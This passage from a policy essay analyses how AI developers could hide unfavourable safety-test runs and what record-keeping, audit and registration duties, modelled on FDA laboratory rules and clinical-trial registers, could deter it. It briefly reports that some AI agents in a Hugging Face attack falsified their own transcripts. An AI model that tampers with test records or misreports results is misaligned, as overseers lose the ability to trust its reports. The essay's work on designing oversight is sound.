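Suppose an on-time release is worth $20 million to a developer, and being caught misreporting would cost it $100 million in fines, lost contracts and a forced withdrawal. Misreporting is then profitable unless the probability of detection, *p*, is at least 20%. A fine as small as New York's $1 million for a first violation would not, by itself, deter this developer even if detection were certain.

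The probability *p* is the product of the chances that the records exist, that somebody with access examines them, that this person notices a gap between them and the published account, and that an authority then acts. Suppose the law ensures that every record survives, an auditor examines a quarter of releases and spots a missing run 80% of the time, and the authority acts in 90% of those cases. Then *p* is 18%, and the developer still gains by misreporting. If the auditor examines half of all releases, *p* rises to 36% and the developer no longer gains. But if only 30% of the sets of records survive at that higher audit rate, *p* falls to about 11%. Retention therefore matters a good deal, but only if somebody compares the records with the published account.

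Arena is an example of the second situation. Its operator, LMArena, ran the private tests itself, so it knew every version's score. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. But LMArena promised to give the pre-release results only to the companies, so a company risked nothing on Arena by publishing only its best score. LMArena also has a commercial reason to keep companies happy. LMArena (2026) announced that it earns revenue from paid evaluations for AI labs, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

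A developer that has hidden four runs can keep the files and risk exposure, or delete them and risk the penalty for missing records. If that penalty is much smaller than the one for hiding runs, a dishonest company has reason to delete the files. To prevent this, the two penalties need to be similar in size, or the authority needs the power to presume that missing runs were unfavourable.

All this assumes that the developer knows it is misreporting. Engineers can usually find a defensible reason to prefer the run they like, and people who believe they are being honest won't think about fines. Requiring them to write down their reason before they see the next score may do more good than the penalty.

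### Reading silence

According to a well-known economic argument, readers should be able to solve this problem without a law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to reveal it. If developers' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with lower scores safer, and no developer publishes, readers assume an average score of 50. Any developer below 50 then gains by publishing. The remaining developers average 75, so those between 50 and 75 publish too. This continues until only the worst would stay silent, and readers treat silence as an admission of a bad score.

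Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down when readers don't know whether a developer has a result. Suppose half of developers never ran the test and have no way to prove it. A developer with a bad score can then hide among them. The developers that publish nothing are the untested ones, whose models would average 50, and those concealing scores that average 79. Together they average about 59, so a developer with a worse score does better by saying nothing, and 41% of those that ran the test are in that position. If readers know that 90% of developers have run the test, the threshold rises to 76 and only 24% of those with results hide them.

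In the five-run case, the developer does publish a score, so readers have no particular reason to ask about others. Llama 4 appeared to have only one Arena result until outsiders investigated.

Dye's result suggests an easy remedy. A developer could publish how many times it ran each test, without the scores, or report each run to a regulator as it starts. Readers would then know that four results were missing and could ask why. The count alone would not help anyone misuse the model. But it would make careful developers look suspicious, because they run more tests and more debugging runs, so it would need the labels that the International Network recommends for separating debugging runs from final ones.

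Economists disagree on how much readers can infer without the count. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a researcher who can report results selectively and whose effort nobody else observes. In equilibrium the researcher discloses everything, but has to do more research than if readers could see the effort. Readers work out how much research would be worthwhile and assume that any missing results were unfavorable, so the researcher has to produce enough results to be believed.

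This works less well if the researcher decides whether to continue after seeing each result. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, notes that readers then generally cannot deduce how many experiments took place, so the published results may not reveal everything. A developer that stops as soon as a run falls below 18 is doing this, so Henry's reassuring result is a poor guide to safety tests.

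### Whether a duty could backfire

Henry also finds that forcing researchers to disclose their results can leave society worse off, because without such a rule they do extra research to prove their honesty, and that research may be valuable. A safety law could similarly discourage testing. If every run creates a file that an opponent might obtain in a lawsuit, a cautious company may run fewer tests or ask its staff to discuss the worrying ones by phone. The risk is greatest under a law that requires records of whatever tests a developer runs but doesn't require any tests, since a developer can avoid keeping records by not testing. A duty to test, like the one in the EU's AI Act, removes this option, which is the easiest way to avoid the requirement.

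In Felgenhauer's model, preregistration can lead to fraud. A researcher can run experiments in private and publish the first favourable one, or fake a result at a cost. Preregistration limits the researcher to one announced experiment. In his worked example, the claim is as likely to be false as true and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments before giving up, so a false claim is published 59% of the time. With preregistration, an honest researcher would publish only 20% of false claims. But the researcher in the example, who cannot try again, fakes the result whenever the only experiment is unfavourable, so every false claim is published.

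In this example, the cost of faking is 0.75, where publishing a true claim is worth 1. By Felgenhauer's formula, raising that cost only slightly, to just over 0.76, would stop this researcher from faking. He treats expected punishment as one source of the cost, so a preregistration rule with a modest penalty for fraud might avoid the problem. A duty to keep records should be less likely to lead to faking, because it does not limit the number of runs, and forging thousands of pages of transcripts is harder than leaving out four scores. How researchers respond to such rules is partly an empirical question, and medicine has much more experience with them than AI does.

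Requiring developers to report their highest score could discourage testing even if nobody cheats. If a model's true rate is 20%, the highest score from five identical runs averages nearly 25%. Each extra run would therefore tend to make the model look more dangerous, and a developer would have good reason to run the test once and stop. If the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and reports the pooled score, an extra run makes the estimate more precise without tending to raise or lower it. The highest score is still the right one to report when the runs differ in method, as with the doubled token limit in the hacking example.

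## Good laboratory practice: records kept so a study can be reconstructed

Companies that make drugs, pesticides and food additives also test the safety of their own products, or pay a laboratory to do it, and regulators rely on the results. Since June 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required laboratories to run and record such studies under its good laboratory practice (GLP) rules (Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 58). The rules cover experiments on animals, plants, microorganisms and parts of them, but not clinical trials on people, which have their own rules. FDA faced much the same problem as the drafters of the replication clause, but it asked for records that would let an inspector reconstruct a study, whether or not anyone could repeat it.

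### Industrial Bio-Test

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. In 1976 the FDA found inconsistent data in one of these studies and began to examine the others. A laboratory assistant later testified that nobody had recorded the rats' body weights for some periods, and that his supervisor made up the missing numbers "out of his head". Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it.

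In 1981 a federal grand jury indicted IBT's former president and three other men over a study of an antibacterial soap ingredient. According to the indictment, IBT reported that the study had lasted 24 months although many of the animals had spent far less time in it, and its tables understated the number of deaths. A federal court convicted three of the four in 1983 under ordinary fraud law.

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to simplify the rules, describes early inspections of toxicology laboratories that found problems so severe that in many cases the agency could not rely on the studies. FDA proposed the GLP rules in November 1976 and issued them in December 1978.

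### From protocol to archive

The good laboratory practice rules, reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*, require one scientist, the study director, to sign a written protocol before a study starts. The protocol sets out the purpose, the animals, the doses, the measurements, the records to keep and the statistical methods. The company that commissioned the study approves it. Any later change by the director needs a reason, a date and a signature, and the laboratory files it with the original.

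The laboratory adds the study to its master schedule on the day the director signs. The schedule lists all the laboratory's safety studies with their start dates and current status, so an inspector can see that a study began even if no report ever appeared.

During the study, staff must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink" and date and sign or initial each entry. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and add the reason, the date and their name. Similar rules apply to corrections in automated systems. These rules would have required IBT's supervisor to sign and falsely date each invented weight or leave the gaps visible. A determined forger could still invent data, but filling in a table at the end of the study would not be enough.

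A quality assurance unit, which may be one person, must also monitor the study and take no part in conducting it. The unit inspects the work in progress, reports problems to the director and management, and compares the final report with the raw data. It signs a statement in the report that lists its inspection dates. FDA (1978) called this work administrative rather than scientific when it issued the rules, so the person need not be a scientist.

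When the study ends, the director sends the protocol, data, specimens and final report to an archive with a named person in charge and restricted entry. If the study lasted more than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a reserve sample of each batch of the substance it tested.

GLP's retention periods are short. A laboratory may choose the shortest one that applies, which for most studies is two years after FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the results. A drug can stay on the market for decades after that. SB 1047's period would have been longer because it began only when a model was withdrawn. But GLP also requires laboratories to keep the records of an abandoned study for at least two years, while SB 1047's replication clause did not cover shelved models.

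### What reconstruction requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022) requires laboratories to keep raw data, which it defines as records of original observations and activities that are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". An inspector should be able to trace a figure in the report back to the individual measurements, and find out who made them and when, without repeating the study.

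Reconstructing a study from its records suits toxicology because repeating the study is slow and expensive. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979), which answers questions from industry, cites the president of a large contract laboratory. He said that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and blamed the rules for half of the increase, or about $85,000 a study. He had an interest in complaining, and FDA offered no estimate of its own.

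In 1978, some laboratories asked FDA to let them keep only the data that contributed substantially to a study. FDA refused because somebody would have to judge which data those were, and a wrong judgement could compromise the study's reconstruction. The same objection applies to the replication clause and the EU's Code of Practice, which both leave that judgement to the developer.

FDA limited what counts as raw data, excluding drafts of reports and the notes a pathologist makes while examining tissue. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the final version of the simplified rules, explains that these notes change as the pathologist refines the diagnosis, and that a second pathologist can check the signed report by looking at the same slides.

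According to letters disclosed in later lawsuits, IBT drafted a report in 1975 describing a product of the chemical company Monsanto as "slightly tumorigenic". After Monsanto objected, IBT changed the wording to say that the product did not appear to cause cancer. GLP would have required IBT to keep the slides, though not the draft, and anyone who re-examined the slides could have judged which wording was right.

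### Inspections and their effect

FDA inspectors may examine and copy all the records the rules require except the quality assurance unit's findings and the actions it recommended. The agency presumably exempted these so that the unit would write frankly. Inspectors can still see which studies the unit inspected and when, and can ask management to certify that it follows up on the findings. The public may request FDA's inspection reports, but the law protects trade secrets that inspectors come across.

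If a laboratory refuses an inspection, FDA will not consider its study in support of a product. This gives FDA leverage even abroad, where it cannot enter without consent. Companies must submit each study with either a statement that the laboratory followed the rules or a detailed account of how it departed from them. FDA can reject a study if the departures may have affected the results.

FDA can also disqualify a laboratory. To do so, it must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have failed or probably would. It may then presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable, and a company relying on one may have to show that the problems did not affect that study.

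Under these sanctions, a company cannot escape a bad result by keeping bad records. It must still submit a study that FDA refuses to count in the product's favour, and FDA may act on any hazard the study reveals. FDA says "a technically bad study can never establish the absence of a safety risk", though it may establish a hazard nobody had suspected.

FDA had evaluated reports of 710 inspections by the end of fiscal year 1982. According to FDA's 1984 proposal, 72% of the reports it had evaluated since 1976 showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant ones that laboratories could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones that they had to correct by a deadline. FDA concluded that the bad laboratories of the 1970s had been exceptions.

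These figures do not clearly show how much the rules improved conduct. They combine inspections from before and after the rules took effect in June 1979, and FDA acknowledged that in 1976 it had not known how common bad testing was. A pilot round of inspections had found that many laboratories already largely complied with the proposed rules, although some may have been preparing for them. FDA was also using the figures to argue that it could safely relax its own rules.

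The evidence that inspections changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence that records alone did. FDA wrote in 1978 that the possibility of an unannounced visit at any time "motivates compliance". That is the agency's opinion of its own work, but the IBT case supports it. FDA began to uncover IBT's fraud by checking the data from one study, three years before the record-keeping rules took effect. Records determine how much an inspector can uncover. Without an archive, an inspector in 1985 could have seen whether the cages were clean but not whether a report from 1983 was true.

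Inspectors can also miss fraud. Able Laboratories, a drug manufacturer, had passed several FDA inspections before four inspectors spent 29 days there in 2005 and found large-scale data falsification, according to Chromatography Online (2025). The fraud centred on the computer system that held the results of chemical analyses, which helps explain why laboratories can no longer treat a paper printout as the official record. Able's case concerned approval inspections rather than GLP, but inspectors of AI testing could miss fraud in the same way if they accepted transcripts exported for them and never saw the original logs. OpenAI's investigators may have been in that position in August 2026.

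Other countries follow matching rules drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981) requires member countries to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and GLP principles. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency notes that a 1989 decision limited this to countries that monitor their laboratories with inspections and study audits. Complying therefore lets a company use one study in many countries. AI developers facing separate rules in Illinois, New York and the EU might accept stricter record-keeping in return for a similar arrangement.

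### The dispute over bisphenol A

A laboratory can comply with GLP, which the OECD describes as "a managerial concept", and still run a study that could never have found the hazard. For example, it could keep perfect records of testing a chemical on a strain of rat that hardly reacts to it. The FDA's draft rules made the study director responsible for choosing appropriate animals or cells. After companies objected, the agency agreed that this was a scientific decision outside the rules, and the final version only requires the director to use the ones named in the protocol.

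This became a public dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. According to critics in *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority promised to consider all the available data, but their guidelines restricted them to a few GLP-compliant studies and they left out nearly 1,000 others. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that compliance was the wrong test for choosing evidence. They did not object to the rules' original purpose, which they described in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) as setting record-keeping standards to make fraud less likely.

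Tyl directed some of the studies that Myers and colleagues had criticised. In her reply, *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* (2009), she objected that they had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official test guidelines. GLP covers how a study is recorded, but the guidelines determine its design, including which effects the laboratory measures. If a compliant study misses an effect, the fault may therefore lie in the guideline.

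vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, answered that Tyl's own research was flawed, chiefly in its treatment of prostate weight in mice. They added that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found effects at low doses, while every industry-funded study had found none. The split is a good reason to suspect the industry's results, but it does not settle the matter. Laboratories outside GLP keep no master schedule, so nobody knows how many exploratory studies found no effect and went unpublished.

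Regulators still disagree about how much bisphenol A is safe. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by a commission of the German Research Foundation, reports that the safe levels regulators have proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000. It criticises EFSA for basing its 2023 value on a change in one type of immune cell in mice, because the effect of that change on health is poorly understood.

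Critics are right that regulators should not ignore a study just because the laboratory did not follow GLP. Following GLP is a reason to believe that a laboratory measured what it reported, but regulators need other grounds for judging whether the measurement was worth making.

### What AI testing could borrow

Most of the laboratory rules have a direct equivalent in the hacking example.

| Laboratory rule | Equivalent in the hacking test | What an inspector could learn |
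|---|---|---|
| Master schedule | A list of rounds, with each entered as it starts | That there were four |
| Signed protocol and changes | Tasks, harness, token limit and grader, fixed in advance | Who doubled the token limit, when and why |
| Raw data | Every transcript and score | How many successes came from leaked files |
| Reserve sample | The weights of the tested model | Whether the developer released the same model |
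| Quality assurance statement | A signed check by someone outside the test team | Whether anyone compared the 41 with the logs |
| Archive with a named keeper | Logs that the test team cannot delete | Who had access to a missing log |

The developer would object that its first three rounds were only preparation. GLP does exempt short "range-finding" studies, which laboratories run to choose doses, if they are properly labeled. But FDA told companies in 1979 that they must still submit such studies with their applications. Under an equivalent rule, the regulator would receive the third round's 57, marked as preliminary. The International Network recommends labels for AI tests, but these come with no duty to submit the results.

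A developer could still plan a weak test under a protocol fixed in advance. If the protocol specified a low token limit and poor instructions, the score would understate the danger even with perfect records. AI testing has few official design guidelines comparable to those in toxicology, so copying GLP alone would risk repeating the bisphenol A dispute. The EU Code's provisions on getting the best performance out of a model begin to fill this gap.

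Transcripts would be easier to archive than tissue because files don't decay. GLP rules allow laboratories to discard fragile specimens once they are too degraded to evaluate, but a developer could keep a model's weights, which are also files, indefinitely as its "reserve sample." Replication is also a more realistic aim for AI tests than for toxicology studies, because rerunning an AI test takes days or weeks rather than two years.

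GLP assumes that a person is responsible for each entry. That assumption fits AI agents badly, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts. In 1978, the FDA let laboratories store data on computers without paper copies only if they had a procedure that "precludes tampering with the stored information". An AI developer would need a procedure that also prevented the model under test from tampering with the records.

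Inspection would be the hardest part to transfer to AI, because FDA's main threat is to disregard a study that a company needs for approval. That threat would mean little to AI developers in the United States, who need no approval to release a model. Without creating a licence, legislators could give inspectors some similar leverage by forbidding a developer to cite a low score in its published risk assessment unless inspectors could read the protocol and transcripts. Regulators could still act on a high score, however poor its records were.

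FDA planned to inspect each laboratory every two years, which would be too seldom for AI companies that release several models in that time. But the list it cited in 1984 had 475 laboratories, and there are far fewer frontier developers. FDA made 710 inspections over roughly six years, or nearly 120 a year, which would be enough to visit each of a dozen developers about ten times a year. It had also run 17 training courses by 1984, with practical exercises in toxicology. AI inspectors would similarly need enough practice running tests to recognise a broken task or a badly chosen token limit in a transcript.

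## Clinical trials: whether registration and reporting rules reduced selective publication

Good laboratory practice requires a laboratory to keep the records of a safety study, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the study. Trials of medicines on people had the same gap. It came out in the early 2000s that the drug company SmithKline Beecham had concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark magazine article reposted by The Good Men Project. Legislators and medical journals have since told sponsors (the companies, universities and hospitals responsible for trials) to announce their trials publicly and to report the results whatever they show. Researchers have had time to measure the effects of these rules.

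### What sponsors must declare and publish

A 1997 act of Congress created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. Each entry states the trial's purpose, its design and who may take part. It also names any secondary outcomes and the *primary outcome*, which is the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. Shortly after 2001, many major journals began to require, as a condition of publication, that trials be registered before they started.

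Naming the primary outcome in advance matters because a trial usually measures many outcomes. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit by luck. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, so the chance is lower. But a researcher who chooses the primary outcome after seeing the data has the same advantage as a company that enters several models on Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best score.

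The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a duty to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. It covers trials of FDA-regulated products with a link to the United States, but not the earliest drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices, according to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial* by the lawyer Gottfried (2026). Sponsors post tables showing how many participants dropped out, the primary and secondary outcomes, and harmful side effects. The duty applies whether the results are good or bad, and whether or not the product reaches the market, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

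The government could not properly enforce the duty until it issued detailed rules in September 2016. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. Even so, an article from The Good Men Project cites an estimate that the act applies to slightly less than a quarter of all clinical trials.

### Positive results in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence for registration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded at least partly by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

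None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration would explain the drop if earlier researchers had been choosing their best outcome after seeing the data. In support of this explanation, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to report that measure as the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

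Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. Unpublished failed trials are also unlikely to matter much, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

They did not test whether a shift to harder targets accounts for the drop, but sorting the trials in their tables by primary outcome shows that it does not. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, about 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

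The comparison still cannot show that registration caused the change, because every trial before 2000 was unregistered, every later one was registered, and other things changed around the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help. NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design "does not allow causal inferences". A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

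*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis of 120 very large trials, found that 33 of them (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 57% rate before 2000 looks high by comparison, which is consistent with selective reporting in that period, although the two samples cover different treatments.

### Outcomes switched after registration

If registration stopped researchers from changing their outcomes, published papers should report the outcomes that were registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, the team listed the outcomes that the researchers had specified beforehand, in a published protocol or a register entry, and looked for each one in the paper.

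Goldacre and colleagues found at least one undisclosed discrepancy in 58 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Researchers are allowed to change an outcome if they say so, and Goldacre and colleagues counted any declared change as correct. They added two outcomes to their own study at the end and declared them.

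The 87% figure overstates the problem, because it includes trials that left out one minor secondary outcome. A more serious fault, failing to report a primary outcome anywhere in the paper, affected 13 of the 67 trials (19%). Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies, which typically found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined whether the discrepancies favoured significant results, and found that they did in half the trials.

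COMPare has no comparison group from before registration, so it cannot show whether outcome switching has become rarer. It does show that outsiders can catch a switch when a trial's outcomes have been publicly declared. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. After COMPare published all its working, critics and colleagues found two mistakes among its 756 discrepancies.

Detecting the switched outcomes had little effect on the published record. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%), some only as online comments. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals officially endorsed the reporting guideline that the papers had broken, but some editors did not seem to understand it. One journal said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and nobody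 had the power to overrule the journals.

### Missing results and fines

Compliance with the duty to post results within a year is easier to measure, because the register shows whether a trial has results. FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered by the law and past their deadline had no results on the register. An analysis cited in the Undark article found that as many as 59% had missed the deadline. Both figures can be right because many sponsors post their results late.

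Universities vary a good deal in how well they register and report trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results on the register for 46%. Within five years, 81% had reported results somewhere, including in journals. The law probably did not cover all of these trials, many of which were small. Still, registration is meant to make researchers name the outcome in advance, and about a third of the teams registered late or not at all.

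Reporting was far worse at UK universities, whose trials the US law mostly does not cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' overdue trials had no results on the American register, and that only four of the 1,468 missing sets of results broke US law. By FDA's figure, 30% of results were missing where the law required reporting, which suggests that the law has some effect. The comparison is rough because FDA's figure includes companies and the British researchers may have published elsewhere.

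The penalties look severe on paper. FDA first sends a private warning. If the sponsor does not correct the problem, the agency can issue and publish a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day. It can also seek an injunction or prosecution, and the sponsor may lose government grants. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that under the guidance FDA "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" from a sponsor that still does nothing.

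FDA has never imposed a fine under these rules. In July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no penalties. The agency sent two more notices in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Oxford University's Bennett Institute, which tracks overdue trials because FDA does not publish a tracker, has estimated that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines.

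Six of the eight entries also show a response letter, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. Some sponsors may have posted their results well before that date, but judging by the letters, FDA does not seem to start counting daily fines on the thirty-first day. Still, the notices seem to work. UAEM, a student-led campaign for access to medicines, criticises the agency for sending so few, yet describes them as "highly successful in yielding compliance". Sponsors who have not received a notice have had little reason to take the reporting rules seriously, because FDA has not yet fined anyone.

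On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent automated email reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. The reminders had no legal force. Nicholas DeVito, who helped build the Oxford tracker, told Undark that researchers had been asking for this, but he worried that it would be a one-off.

Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* reports that Europe's drug regulator sent similar reminder emails without any legal power to enforce reporting, and that reporting rates then rose substantially, even for very old trials. The rise was largest in countries whose national regulators also sent reminders. The argument comes from campaigners who favour reminders, but a general change in attitudes would not easily explain the difference between countries. The pattern fits the view that many sponsors miss the deadline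 through neglect. Reminders would have less effect on a company that knowingly hid results, as SmithKline Beecham did.

Sponsors also report more reliably when FDA requires a study as part of approving a drug. RAPS's *Study* covers a July 2026 analysis which found that companies had completed the required follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of these drugs and published most of the results. In these cases, FDA knows which studies to expect, and the company wants to keep its product on the market.

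### Journals that require shared data

Registers hold summaries. Psychology offers some evidence on what outsiders can do with the underlying data, because the journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to share theirs in March 2015. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, examined 591 of its articles from before and after the change. The share with a statement that data were available rose from 25% to 78%, and the share with data that outsiders could use, meaning complete, readable files with clear labels, rose from 6% to 49%.

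Hardwicke and colleagues used a stronger design than the comparison of heart trials. Data sharing was already becoming more common before the policy, so they modelled that trend and looked for a jump on top of it. An article submitted just after the policy was about 1.5 times as likely to say that its data were available as one submitted just before. Some doubt remains about whether the policy caused the jump, because the journal got a new editor at the same time and authors who disliked sharing may have submitted elsewhere.

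They then tried to *reproduce* the main numbers in 35 articles with usable data, by repeating the reported calculations.

| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced from the files and the article alone | 11 |
| Reproduced after the authors helped | 11 |
| Not fully reproduced, even with the authors' help | 13 |

The failures were mostly small. Of 1,324 values, 64 were still wrong by 10% or more after the authors had helped, but no error changed whether a result was statistically significant. The team judged that the errors were unlikely to change the conclusions of 10 of the 13 articles, and could not tell for the other three.

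Over half of the problems that the team traced came from articles that did not fully describe the analysis. The raw scores were available, but the articles did not state which participants the authors had excluded or which version of a test they had run. *Cognition* did not require authors to share their analysis code. The team had to consult the authors about two-thirds of the articles, and a developer's engineers might be hard to reach by the end of SB 1047's retention period, five years after the developer withdrew the model.

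Reproducibility rates differ between fields. Hardwicke and colleagues cite one check in which only 4 of 24 political science articles could be reproduced without help, and another in which 14 of 17 medical trials could.

### Which duties the evidence supports

These rules combine four measures that legislators can adopt separately.

| Measure | Main evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
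| Declaring tests in advance | Benefits in large heart trials fell from 57% to 8% (Kaplan and Irvin) | How much of the fall came from other changes around 2000 |
| Letting outsiders compare | Undeclared changes found in 87% of trials (Goldacre and colleagues); 22 of 35 articles reproduced (Hardwicke and colleagues) | Whether checking makes later reports more accurate |
| Punishing breaches | Formal notices usually brought results, and reminders seem to have raised reporting in Europe | Whether fines work, since FDA has imposed none |
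| Keeping records | No study here tests it separately | Its effect |

The evidence best supports public declaration in advance. The fall in positive results in the heart trials is too large to ignore, even though its cause is uncertain. Declaration also made the other checks possible. Goldacre and colleagues could find switched outcomes only because researchers had written down the original ones, and FDA could write to sponsors about 3,000 missing results only because the trials were on the register.

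The evidence on comparison is good but narrower. It shows that outsiders can find errors quickly and cheaply when they have the material, but not that anybody corrects them. The journals' response to COMPare suggests that it is risky to rely on bodies that have no obligation to act. A notice addressed to a named sponsor works better than a large fine that everyone knows will not be imposed. *Cognition* had a more practical sanction because it could refuse to publish an article, but 22% of authors still published without a data statement because the journal did not check consistently.

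No study described here tests a duty to keep records on its own. FDA's 1979 laboratory rules introduced archives and inspections together, so the effect of archives alone cannot be isolated. Hardwicke and colleagues offer a hint of what happens without such a duty. When researchers asked for the data behind 111 highly cited articles in psychology and psychiatry, they could not get 76 of the datasets. Some authors may have refused to share their data and others may have lost it, and a retention rule would help only with lost data. An experiment on retention alone would also be hard to design, because a stored file has no visible effect until somebody reads it. The duty by itself seems most likely to have little effect on what developers publish.

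The replication clause in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act therefore relies on the measure with the least evidence behind it. Under a rule modelled on trial registers, the developer in the hacking example would file a short entry before the first round. The entry would specify the 100 tasks, without having to reveal their content, along with the token limit, the 50% threshold and the score that would decide the outcome. The developer could still change the token limit but would have to disclose the change, and the register would show that a third round had taken place.

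Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs patients, doctors and hospitals, so a company cannot easily run one in secret, see how it turns out and then register it. A developer can run 100 hacking tasks overnight on its own servers and register the test afterwards only if it likes the result. A register of AI tests would need some independent check on when testing began, such as the developer's computing records.

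New York's amended act will require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but not to register the tests. This resembles the 2007 duty to post trial results, but with no equivalent of the list of trials, so a New York official could not tell which tests to send reminders about when results were missing.
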